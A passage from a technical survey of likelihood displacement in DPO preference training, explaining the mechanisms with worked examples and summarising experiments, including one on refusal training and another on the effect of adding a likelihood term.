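A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. If the summed hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers, $H_w$ and $H_l$, are at right angles, the score is $-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$, which is strongly negative. If they are equal, the score is 0. If $H_l$ points the same way as $H_w$ and is twice as long, the score is $+\lVert H_w\rVert^2$. A long rejected answer therefore tends to score high. For Llama 3 8B on a common chat dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different answers were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected answer mostly add to the score. A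 second version of CHES divides by the answers' lengths to reduce this effect.

CHES describes one pair, but a training set contains many. Razin and colleagues show that, for one-token answers, a second pair can also push down the first pair's preferred token when the two prompts have similar hidden states. This happens if that token is the rejected one in the second pair. A dataset that teaches a model to write "May" after one instruction and "05" after another could contain such pairs. Even if the second pair doesn't include the first pair's preferred token, it still pushes that token down whenever the model, given the first prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's preferred token than to its rejected one.

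### Gradient entanglement

The analysis so far relies on free hidden states, but a more general formula needs no assumption about the network's architecture. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, start with the gradients of the two log probabilities with respect to all the weights. Call these $g_w$ and $g_l$. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so to a first approximation

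$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive and combines the step size with the factor by which DPO weights the pair. The term $g_w\cdot g_l$ appears in both formulas, so neither answer's change depends on its own gradient alone. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

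The preferred answer's probability falls when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. In the shared-state example, the gradients are scalars, $g_w = 0.5$ and $g_l = 1.5$. Their product is 0.75 and $g_w^2$ is 0.25, so the rate for No is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. Theorems 1 and 3 can be read as expanding this condition by writing the inner product in terms of token vectors and hidden states.

The preferred answer's probability can fall only if its gradient is shorter than the rejected answer's, because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. If the rejected answer's gradient is twice as long, a cosine similarity above 0.5 is enough to cause a fall. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer often does have the longer gradient. If the preferred answer's gradient is longer instead, strong alignment between the gradients makes both answers more likely.

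This matters for a developer who runs SFT on the target first. SFT leaves small prediction errors on the target, which usually make its gradient small, while a rejected answer that the model predicts poorly still has a large gradient. The target's high starting probability gives it more room to fall and does not make the condition for falling harder to meet. Razin and colleagues observed displacement both with and without an initial SFT phase.

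Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length before combining them. To a first approximation, this prevents the preferred answer's probability from falling and the rejected answer's from rising. But in the shared-state example, both gradients are positive numbers, so the division makes them equal and they cancel, leaving the probabilities of No and Never unchanged.

### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

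In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) traced displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other, and proposed the DPOP loss as a remedy. Yuan and colleagues used the same assumptions to work out what one DPO step does at each position when two answers of equal length differ in a single token.

Suppose the preferred answer is "Payment is due within 30 days of receipt of this notice" and the rejected answer has "31" instead of "30". The tokens before the number have the same context in both answers, so their log probabilities are the same and cancel in the margin. Training on this pair therefore doesn't directly raise or lower them. If the model gives "within" a probability of 0.01, the pair provides no signal to raise it.

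At the number itself, the pair works like a one-token preference, and in this simplified model, which treats scores as adjustable, "30" gains.

The tokens after the number are the same in both answers, but their contexts differ. Pal and colleagues assume that the model is more confident of the correct continuation after the preferred token than after the rejected one. That is plausible for a string the model has partly learned, since an error makes the context less familiar. DPO raises the probability of each shared token after the preferred token and lowers it after the rejected one. If the assumption holds, the downward gradient is larger, because the model's prediction error is larger after the rejected token.

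Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 after "30" and 0.7 after "31", with the rest on one other word. The prediction errors are $(0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.3, -0.3)$. If both contexts draw on the same scores, the log probability of the correct word after "30" changes at a rate of

$$(0.1,-0.1)\cdot\big[(0.1,-0.1) - (0.3,-0.3)\big] = 0.02 - 0.06 = -0.04.$$

If the number gains 0.5, as "No" did with independent scores, 13 later tokens like this one are enough to make the whole target less likely, even while the model gets better at choosing the right number.

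The two sums in Theorem 3 give the same −0.04 for this position if the hidden states after "30" and "31" are equal and have length 1. But the theorem also includes an upward push on the preferred answer's hidden states, which are modeled as separate from those of the rejected answer. In a real network, the hidden states of nearly identical contexts tend to move together, so the theorem may understate how much the preferred answer's probability falls when the two answers are near-copies.

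Yuan and colleagues tested the role of the shared ending by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred and rejected answers differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The preferred answer's log probability rose when the answer was just that single token, fell when the word "sentiment" followed, and fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two answers also became more similar as the ending grew longer. At the level of individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some shared words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

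The order of these results fits the theory, but in the runs with an ending, the preferred answer's probability fell even though the measured gradients did not meet the theory's exact condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Similar gradients are therefore a warning sign, but the condition is not a reliable test of whether a given run will lower that probability.

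### The squeezing effect

Another explanation involves only the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) examines what happens when training lowers the probability of one token while the hidden state stays fixed. The step lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gains the most.

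With the same starting probabilities as before, a training step that only penalizes Never raises the score of No by 0.6 units and that of Yes by 0.3, and lowers that of Never by 0.9. As a result, the log probability of No rises by 0.24, while that of Yes falls by 0.06 and that of Never by 1.26. Yes becomes less likely even though its score went up, because the score of No went up more. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens and the rejected token is already unlikely.

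For the same pair, squeezing should raise the probability of No, the most probable token, whereas the shared hidden state should lower it. DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred token. Razin and colleagues object that in Ren's setting, where the hidden state is fixed, this upward push always outweighs any loss from squeezing, so squeezing alone cannot explain displacement.

Ren accepts that squeezing cancels when both tokens follow the same context, but replies that this holds only up to the first difference between two answers. After "I think" and "I don't believe", the model predicts from different contexts, so the two pushes no longer cancel fully, and the remainder can build up over many tokens and steps. To test this, Ren trained a small model with frozen random features on random sequences, where it predicted each token from the previous one using a vocabulary of 16. Training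 on preferred sequences alone made its predictions flatter, while adding an equal number of rejected tokens made them more peaked. This supports the claim that squeezing survives in paired training, though an experiment on random sequences cannot show how much of the displacement in a language model comes from squeezing.

Ren also tracked the probability of answers to 500 prompts while training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models (released in 2023 and early 2024, with up to 2.8 billion parameters). These included the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and random strings of words. In a run with ten epochs of SFT followed by DPO, most of them lost probability much faster during DPO than during SFT, at the same learning rate. Even the random strings became less likely, although they resembled neither the preferred nor the rejected answer.

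One sequence became more probable, with its average log probability rising from about −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. Ren built this sequence by taking the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding tokens of the preferred answer. The sequence may not be fluent, and the model would not necessarily write it, because each token was chosen to follow the preferred answer's text rather than the sequence's own earlier tokens.

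Whether squeezing helps exact reproduction depends on which sequence that is. If every target token already ranks first, as greedy decoding requires, the sequence is the target, and squeezing should make it more likely. If a target token ranks second at any position, squeezing there favours the top-ranked token instead.

The DPO loss also keeps producing a substantial gradient long after the rejected answer has become rare. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight on a pair's gradient is still more than half its initial value at a margin of 10. A log probability cannot rise above zero, so the preferred answer "No", starting at a probability of 0.6, can add at most 0.51 to the margin. To reach a margin of 30, the probability of the rejected answer "Never" would have to fall to about $10^{-14}$.

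Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, blame this lingering push for unstable training in models that process images and text. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a weight that approaches zero as the model's average log probability per token on that answer falls. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model scored 89.6% on a test of visual questions when trained with CW-DPO and 84.9% when trained with DPO. CW-DPO also changes the SFT stage, but in Zhang and colleagues' ablations the weight was the main source of the gains.

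Ren proposes running SFT on both answers before DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower its probability. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the standard pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. In chat, many rejected answers are still reasonable replies, but when the target is an exact string, this remedy would first teach the model the error that DPO then has to remove.

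### Which similarity matters for exact strings

Near-copies are the natural rejected answers for teaching exactness, but they combine several of these risks. The competing tokens may have similar vectors, training on the pair does not directly raise the probability of the text before the error, and the shared text after the error can lose probability. The bag-of-words analysis by Fisch and colleagues likewise found that the preferred answer's probability falls faster when the two answers are similar.

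Razin and colleagues dispute that edit distance is a good general measure of this risk. They sorted pairs from chat datasets by different kinds of similarity and trained on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores and gained probability in groups with low scores, while edit distance did not predict the losses. This is good evidence about chat data, where two answers can share few words and still have similar hidden states. It is weaker evidence about single-token edits, which are probably rare in such data.

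The CHES formula is also poor at distinguishing near-copies. Their summed hidden states are almost equal, so the score is close to zero whether the error comes early or late. The formula sets all coefficients to 1, which removes the difference between 0.02 and 0.06 that lowered the probability of the later tokens in the payment example. CHES can help a developer compare ordinary preference pairs, but for near-copies the position of the error matters more than the score.

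Zhang and colleagues attribute the danger to easy negatives, answers that the model already finds very unlikely. Their method gives these less weight and keeps hard negatives at nearly full weight. A near-copy would usually count as hard, because one wrong token barely lowers the average log probability. If 39 tokens of a 40-token string each have a probability of 0.9 and the wrong token has 0.01, the average log probability per token is −0.22, equivalent to a probability of 0.80 per token. A method designed to prevent squeezing could therefore leave the near-copy problem in place.

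The recent paper *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon, which it attributes to prediction errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. It is clearer to treat displacement as the outcome and squeezing as one possible cause, because the preferred token in the No and Never example loses probability even without squeezing.

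The two answers in a preference pair can also be similar in quality. In one example from Lan (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, the answers have rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, but the preference label records only which is better. Lan adjusts the weight of the rejected answer using prior knowledge of the rewards. When the task is to reproduce an exact string, two answers can differ by one character and still have rewards of 1 and 0, so a small difference in wording is no reason to penalize the wrong answer less.

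Yuan and colleagues propose a loss that learns which tokens distinguish the two answers and compares only those. On the payment notice, it would ideally compare only "30" and "31", so it would no longer directly lower the probability of the words after the number. The hidden state before the number could still move in a direction that favours some third token, as it did towards Yes, and the loss would still do nothing to raise the probability of the shared words.

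## Experiments that track probabilities during preference training

According to the theory, the preferred answer can lose probability even when training uses a single preference pair whose answers are one token each. Razin and colleagues tested this case on three open models from 2024: OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and each answer was a single token such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never". After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they picked one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it with $\beta = 0.1$. They did this ten times for each setting and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training cannot explain the results.

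The preferred token lost at least 0.21 of probability at some stage in every setting, and up to 0.96:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall during training | Change from start after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | +0.02 at most |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
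| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | +0.02 at most |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

The third column gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so it can differ greatly from the net change. The SFT stage had assigned each prompt one of several suitable words at random, which left room for the preferred token's probability to rise. In Llama, "Yes" gained 0.53 in probability in the first five steps of DPO and then lost nearly all its probability. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was still more probable after 100 steps than at the start, despite the fall.

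Whether training appears to have raised the preferred answer's probability can therefore depend on when the run stops. In a version of the experiment without SFT, Llama was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" rose by 0.88 in five steps and later fell from 0.99 to almost zero. At step 25, "certain" had gained the most probability, up by 0.93, but by step 100 "Sure" was 0.99 above its starting point. Such recoveries are not typical of longer training on many pairs. Ren found that the preferred answer's probability eventually decays as DPO continues, and in the summary experiment by Pipano and colleagues, almost all preferred answers whose probability fell in the first epoch kept losing probability.

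### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The drop in Llama's probability for "Yes" was benign in this sense. After 100 steps, "yes" with a leading space had gained 0.69 in probability, "yes" without the space 0.26, and "Yes" with a leading space 0.02. The model still agreed with the statement, but it had almost stopped producing the exact token it was supposed to learn.

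Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" caused catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which probability shifts to a response with the opposite meaning. Within five steps, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. The reversal did not last. By step 25, "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90, and by step 100 the gains were split between that token and its capitalized form. The tokens that had gained the most by step 100 did not have the opposite meaning in any of the six settings.

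Wrong spellings thus persisted longer than wrong meanings in these runs. How much harm this displacement does depends on how the developer checks the output. A program that removes spaces and ignores capitals would accept Llama's answers, but an exact-match test would reject almost all of them.

Training with IPO also lowered OLMo's probability for "No", from 0.88 to 0.01, but Llama's probability for "Yes" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. The IPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower because higher rates made training unstable. This difference in learning rate makes the smaller drops weak evidence that IPO is safer.

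### Chat pairs sorted by similarity

Experiments with one-token answers leave out most of what happens in ordinary preference data, so Razin and colleagues took pairs from UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat answers rated by GPT-4, and AlpacaFarm, which includes human preferences. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, which measures how similar the two answers' hidden states are, and selected 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each group for one epoch, only 16 steps at a batch size of 32.

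On UltraFeedback, the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly, with the largest drops in probability at the top. Razin and colleagues repeated the procedure with edit distance and with the inner product of the two answers' last hidden states. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs, and the preferred answers gained probability in almost every group chosen using these measures.

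That last result is also evidence that displacement is not inevitable. Most of these groups contained a mixture of CHES scores, and a short run of DPO on them raised the probability of the preferred answers. The severe drops came from groups where high-scoring pairs were concentrated. In one typical high-scoring pair, both answers explained how to make a fishtail braid, with 268 tokens in the preferred answer and 564 in the rejected one. In one low-scoring pair, the preferred answer was a full recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected answer was only 16 tokens long and contained no recipe.

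### Training a model to refuse

The refusal experiment shows that displacement can change what a model writes as well as the probabilities behind it. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. They trained on 85% of about 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself. A judging model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

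Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. The training had no goal that competed with refusing, such as staying helpful.

These pairs were on-policy data, meaning that the model being trained had generated the answers, including the preferred refusals. The displacement therefore can't be explained by preferred answers written by people or other models, to which the trained model may assign low probability from the start. On-policy sampling may even have contributed to the problem, since a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals to compare. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs with two refusals and pairs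 with two compliant answers, both sets lowered the refusal rate.

They then compared three remedies. The first added a likelihood term to the loss. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The third replaced the data with pairs labelled by people. Each of these pairs contained a refusal and a compliant answer, and the responses came from a range of other models.

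| Training | Gemma: change in preferred log probability | Llama: change in preferred log probability | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Prevented the fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Raised refusals more than the likelihood term did |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Prevented the fall |

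Filtering was better at increasing refusals but worse at keeping the preferred answers likely. A change of −27.7 means that a typical preferred refusal became about a trillion times less likely, yet Llama refused more often. This is possible because a refusal can be worded in countless ways, so the model can drop one wording and still refuse with others. A developer who needs one particular refusal, word for word, would prefer the likelihood term, the only remedy that raised the preferred answers' probability on the original pairs. The remedies ranked the same way when Razin and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO.

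Training on the human-labelled pairs raised the probability of the preferred answers even though the pairs came from other models, so the contrast between the two answers probably mattered more than which model wrote them. However, those runs used a learning rate five times lower than the others, which confounds the comparison. Keeping up to 15% of the original pairs worked as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

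### Recent measurements

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its relatives. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when a 410-million-parameter Pythia model went from SFT to DPO, the preferred and rejected answers could both lose probability even as the separation between them improved. Probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in.

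In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, on 100 preference pairs. The preferred answers' log probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew from 11.7 to 128.6. DPO optimizes this gap, so its objective improved greatly even though the preferred answers became less likely.

They also measured how training effort spreads over the data by adding up the weight DPO gives each pair's gradient. In GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs had about 11% of the total weight at first and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. The other pairs had reached wide margins, so DPO had mostly stopped training on them. If an exact string belongs to one of these pairs, DPO does little more to raise its probability, even if that probability is still low.

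### How often the preferred answer overtakes the rejected one

Displacement is a drop in the preferred answer's probability. Chen and colleagues studied a separate failure, in which the preferred answer remains less probable than the rejected one. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answer often lost probability but stayed more probable than the rejected one, so either failure can occur without the other.

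Chen and colleagues first worked out how well a perfectly trained model would rank the pairs. If a fraction $\alpha$ of judges prefers $y_w$, perfect optimization of either DPO or RLHF gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and three judges in four preferring $y_w$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which is enough to reverse many wrong rankings. For Zephyr 7B DPO on AlpacaFarm, the ideal accuracy was 99% at the middle of the range of $\beta$ values considered, but the actual accuracy, without correction for length, was 42%.

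Published models may have trained on other data, so Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human preferences released by Anthropic and checked how they ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. The margin kept growing, but mostly on pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

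Their Theorem 4.1 explains how the loss can fall so far without correcting a ranking. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log probability higher by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.127 if $c$ is 20, and to 0.007 if $c$ is 50. When the rejected answer is a near-copy with one wrong token, $c$ is usually small, so the ranking is easier to correct than when the rejected answer is long and in a different style. Ranking accuracy could therefore be higher for exact reproduction than for chat.

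Running SFT on the preferred answers first did not noticeably improve the rankings in these experiments. SFT gives the model no information about the rejected answers, and raising the probability of one good answer may also raise the probability of similar ones. This is a weakness when the goal is to rank two chat replies, but SFT can still teach an exact string by making it much more probable than everything else.

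### Separating the upward and downward pushes

All the measurements so far record the combined effect of raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two. They let a DPO run finish, collected the final model's greedy answers to held-out prompts, and called these answers endpoints. At the saved checkpoints, they then estimated whether raising the preferred answer alone, or lowering the rejected answer alone, would make the endpoints more or less likely. Each estimate is the inner product of the gradient for that change and the gradient of the loss on the endpoints. It closely matched the actual change after one training step.

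One experiment used Pythia 2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback after SFT. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the upward push on preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement toward its endpoints, while the downward push showed no clear tendency to move it that way. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward push contributed more early in training, when the downward push worked against it, but the downward push contributed more later. Qwen3 1.7B, a 2025 model, showed a similar late change.

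Wang and colleagues use these results to argue against explaining a whole DPO run by squeezing, in which penalizing a rejected answer shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Squeezing describes a single step, and its effect on the final answers may not persist when training also raises the probability of preferred answers. They did find a lasting effect when training only pushed probabilities down, in a method for making models forget data.

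The pushes that moved the model away from its endpoints were still useful. Removing the downward push early in training, or the upward push late, lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues then tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the upward push to the downward one, and it had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO.

These findings favour DPO for general chat, but they are less informative about exact strings. An endpoint is whatever the final model writes, which may not be the preferred answer. If displacement has moved the model from "Yes" to "yes", a push toward "yes" counts as a push toward the endpoint. The gradual schedule would also be risky for exact reproduction, because once the shift is complete, no term in the loss raises the target's probability.

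### When a lower probability does no harm

Displacement is often harmless for general quality, and sometimes accompanies improvement. Razin and colleagues note that many developers have used DPO successfully to improve instruction-following, and they do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024). They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers once it is large enough. They tried six settings for each method and tracked the average log probability per token of preferred answers in a validation set.

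Quality usually peaked in the middle of the range of that log probability instead of rising steadily with it. A reward model judged quality by comparing the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fitted the relation between log probability and quality with about 25% less error than a straight line. Making the preferred answers as likely as possible and the rejected ones as unlikely as possible did not give the best model either. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimization.

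They attribute this to diversity. Models that gave the preferred answers somewhat lower probability used more varied wording, and up to a point, this variety correlated with better results on new prompts. When a request has many good replies, the preferred answer is only one example of what the developer wants. A model that copies it too closely may learn its incidental wording as well as what makes it good.

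This defence depends on how the developer scores the answers. If $s(y)$ is the score of an answer, the average score under sampling is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(y).$$

In chat, many answers have high scores, so probability can move from the preferred answer to others that are just as good. If the preferred answer falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and equally good replies gain the difference, the average score stays the same. In exact reproduction, $s(y)$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other string, so the average score is the target's probability. The same shift then cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, because any probability that spreads to other strings produces errors.

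Shi and colleagues also found that the relation changes when answers are less open-ended. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, using greedy decoding, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Models that gave preferred answers higher log probability scored better on both sets. The trend remained when GPT-4o judged the answers, so differences in phrasing probably don't explain it.

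Factual recall is closer to exact reproduction than chat is, so this result limits how far the benefits of lower probability extend. The evidence is still indirect, because the log probabilities came from chat answers in UltraFeedback, while the scores came from separate factual questions. Those scores were based on word overlap, so partly correct answers also earned credit. The models with lower log probabilities may also have forgotten facts because they had moved further from their starting points.

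Under greedy decoding, displacement does no harm as long as every target token still ranks first. Shi and colleagues' warning signs for open-ended training include a reversal in the entropy of the ten most likely tokens. This entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. As the preferred answer loses probability, entropy first rises because other tokens are catching up. If it then starts to fall, other tokens may have overtaken those of the preferred answer. In the DPO and IPO runs, this turning point often coincided with the start of a decline in quality.

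Low entropy is an ambiguous warning sign for an exact string because it is desirable when the favoured token is the right one. Since the target is known in advance, a developer can check the rank and probability of each target token directly. Shi and colleagues' other warning sign, a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens, is bad in either case when the model samples its output. More of the probability has gone to unlikely tokens, and sampling one of them is enough to spoil an exact match.

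## What adding a likelihood term does

Pairwise preference objectives can leave the preferred answer improbable because they contain only the difference between two log probabilities. The most direct remedy is to add a likelihood term, the SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

This combination is usually called DPO+NLL, after the negative log-likelihood term it adds. Some other preference methods, such as CPO and ORPO, include a likelihood term in their original objectives.

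In both of the earlier endings, the target is 100 times as probable as the rejected answer and the DPO loss is 0.489. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the likelihood term adds 0.10 to the loss if the target ends at a probability of 0.60 and 0.92 if it ends at 0.01. The totals are 0.59 and 1.41, so the combined loss is lower for the ending in which the target is more probable.

The term also removes the worst minimizers of DPO. When the target's probability fell to one in a million and the rejected answer's to $10^{-26}$, the DPO loss was only 0.01, but adding the likelihood term raises the total to 2.77. For a single pair, the total can approach zero only if the target's probability approaches 1. This holds for any positive $\alpha$, although a very small $\alpha$ may make little difference in a run that stops early.

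Some implementations divide the likelihood term by the number of tokens in the answer. For a 40-token target and the same weight of 0.2, the totals become 0.492 and 0.512. The better ending still has the lower loss, but the gap shrinks from 0.82 to 0.02. A reported weight is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states whether the term is a sum or an average.

### The term as a floor

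Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, arrive at the same loss by way of a constraint. They minimize the DPO loss subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] \ge c,$$

where $c$ is a floor under the average log probability of the preferred answers. The standard method for such problems, the Lagrangian, adds $\alpha$ times the shortfall, $c - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)]$, to the loss. Since $c$ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, and what remains is DPO+NLL.

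In practice, the likelihood term is looser than a floor in some ways and stricter in others. The developer chooses $\alpha$, but the floor $c$ is whatever average the best model for that $\alpha$ reaches, which nobody knows before training. The floor also applies to the average over the whole dataset, so one target can lose probability if others gain enough. The term is stricter in that its weight is fixed, so it keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred answers until training ends, whereas a real floor would have no effect once the average was safely above it.

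Wang and colleagues used the term when training Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow an exact rule, which was to return a random integer from a given range and nothing else. Each training example compared a group of numbers spread evenly over the range with a group spread unevenly. Without the likelihood term, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range. This makes sense if both groups contained only valid numbers, because comparing them would then teach the model to spread its numbers evenly but not to stay within the range. Wang and colleagues report this result in a footnote and give no failure rate.

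### What changes in a training step

Write $k = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ for DPO's factor on both gradients, which starts at 0.05 when $\beta = 0.1$ and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The likelihood term adds $\alpha$ to the factor for the preferred answer only. To a first approximation, the preferred answer's log probability then changes in proportion to

$$(k + \alpha)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - k\; g_w\cdot g_l,$$

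where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log probabilities, as before. The preferred answer gains if

$$\alpha > k\left(\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} - 1\right).$$

In the example with a shared hidden state, the gradients were 0.5 for the preferred token "No" and 1.5 for the rejected token "Never". The expression in brackets is therefore 2, so $\alpha$ must exceed 0.1 for the log probability of "No" to rise at the start of training. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that log probability changes at a rate of +0.025, compared with −0.025 without the likelihood term.

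However, "Never" now gains three times as fast as "No", and the margin shrinks. That model has only one number to adjust, so it cannot raise one token and lower the other. A real network has many more, but the two parts of the loss can still conflict when the answers are similar.

When the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, the likelihood term provides a training signal that the preference comparison lacks. In the payment notice, it also raises the probability of the words before the number, which cancel in the preference margin because both responses share them.

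In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, DPO made the words after the number less likely. With the likelihood term added, they become more likely if $\alpha$ exceeds $2k$, which is again 0.1 at the start. Averaging the likelihood term over tokens makes this harder to achieve, because in a 40-token target even $\alpha = 1$ contributes only 0.025 to each token. Words like these would keep losing probability until the margin reached about 20, when $k$ would be small enough for the likelihood term to outweigh the DPO term.

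### Ablations on reasoning tasks

Pang, Yuan and colleagues ran the best-known ablation of the term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and had it write 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Solutions with the correct final answer became preferred answers and the others became rejected ones, which gave about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They averaged the likelihood term over tokens and chose $\alpha = 1$ from four values between 0.25 and 2.

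They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, which has competition problems. These are the accuracies after one round of training:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
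| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised its score by 11.3 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. The ARC-Challenge gain is small for a test of 1,172 questions.

The log probabilities moved as the theory predicts. On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely under DPO and more likely once the loss included the likelihood term, while the margin grew in both cases. On the other two tasks, the preferred solutions barely gained probability under DPO but gained noticeably with the term. When DPO failed to improve on MATH, the probabilities stagnated rather than clearly falling, so displacement may not fully explain the failure.

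Starting from an SFT model did not remove the need for a likelihood term. On GSM8K and MATH, running DPO after SFT made the model less accurate than SFT alone, and on GSM8K the preferred solutions lost even more probability than when DPO started from the original model. SFT only sets DPO's starting point, and the DPO loss doesn't penalize losing the probability SFT gained, whereas a likelihood term acts at every step. With the likelihood term, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with or without the SFT stage.

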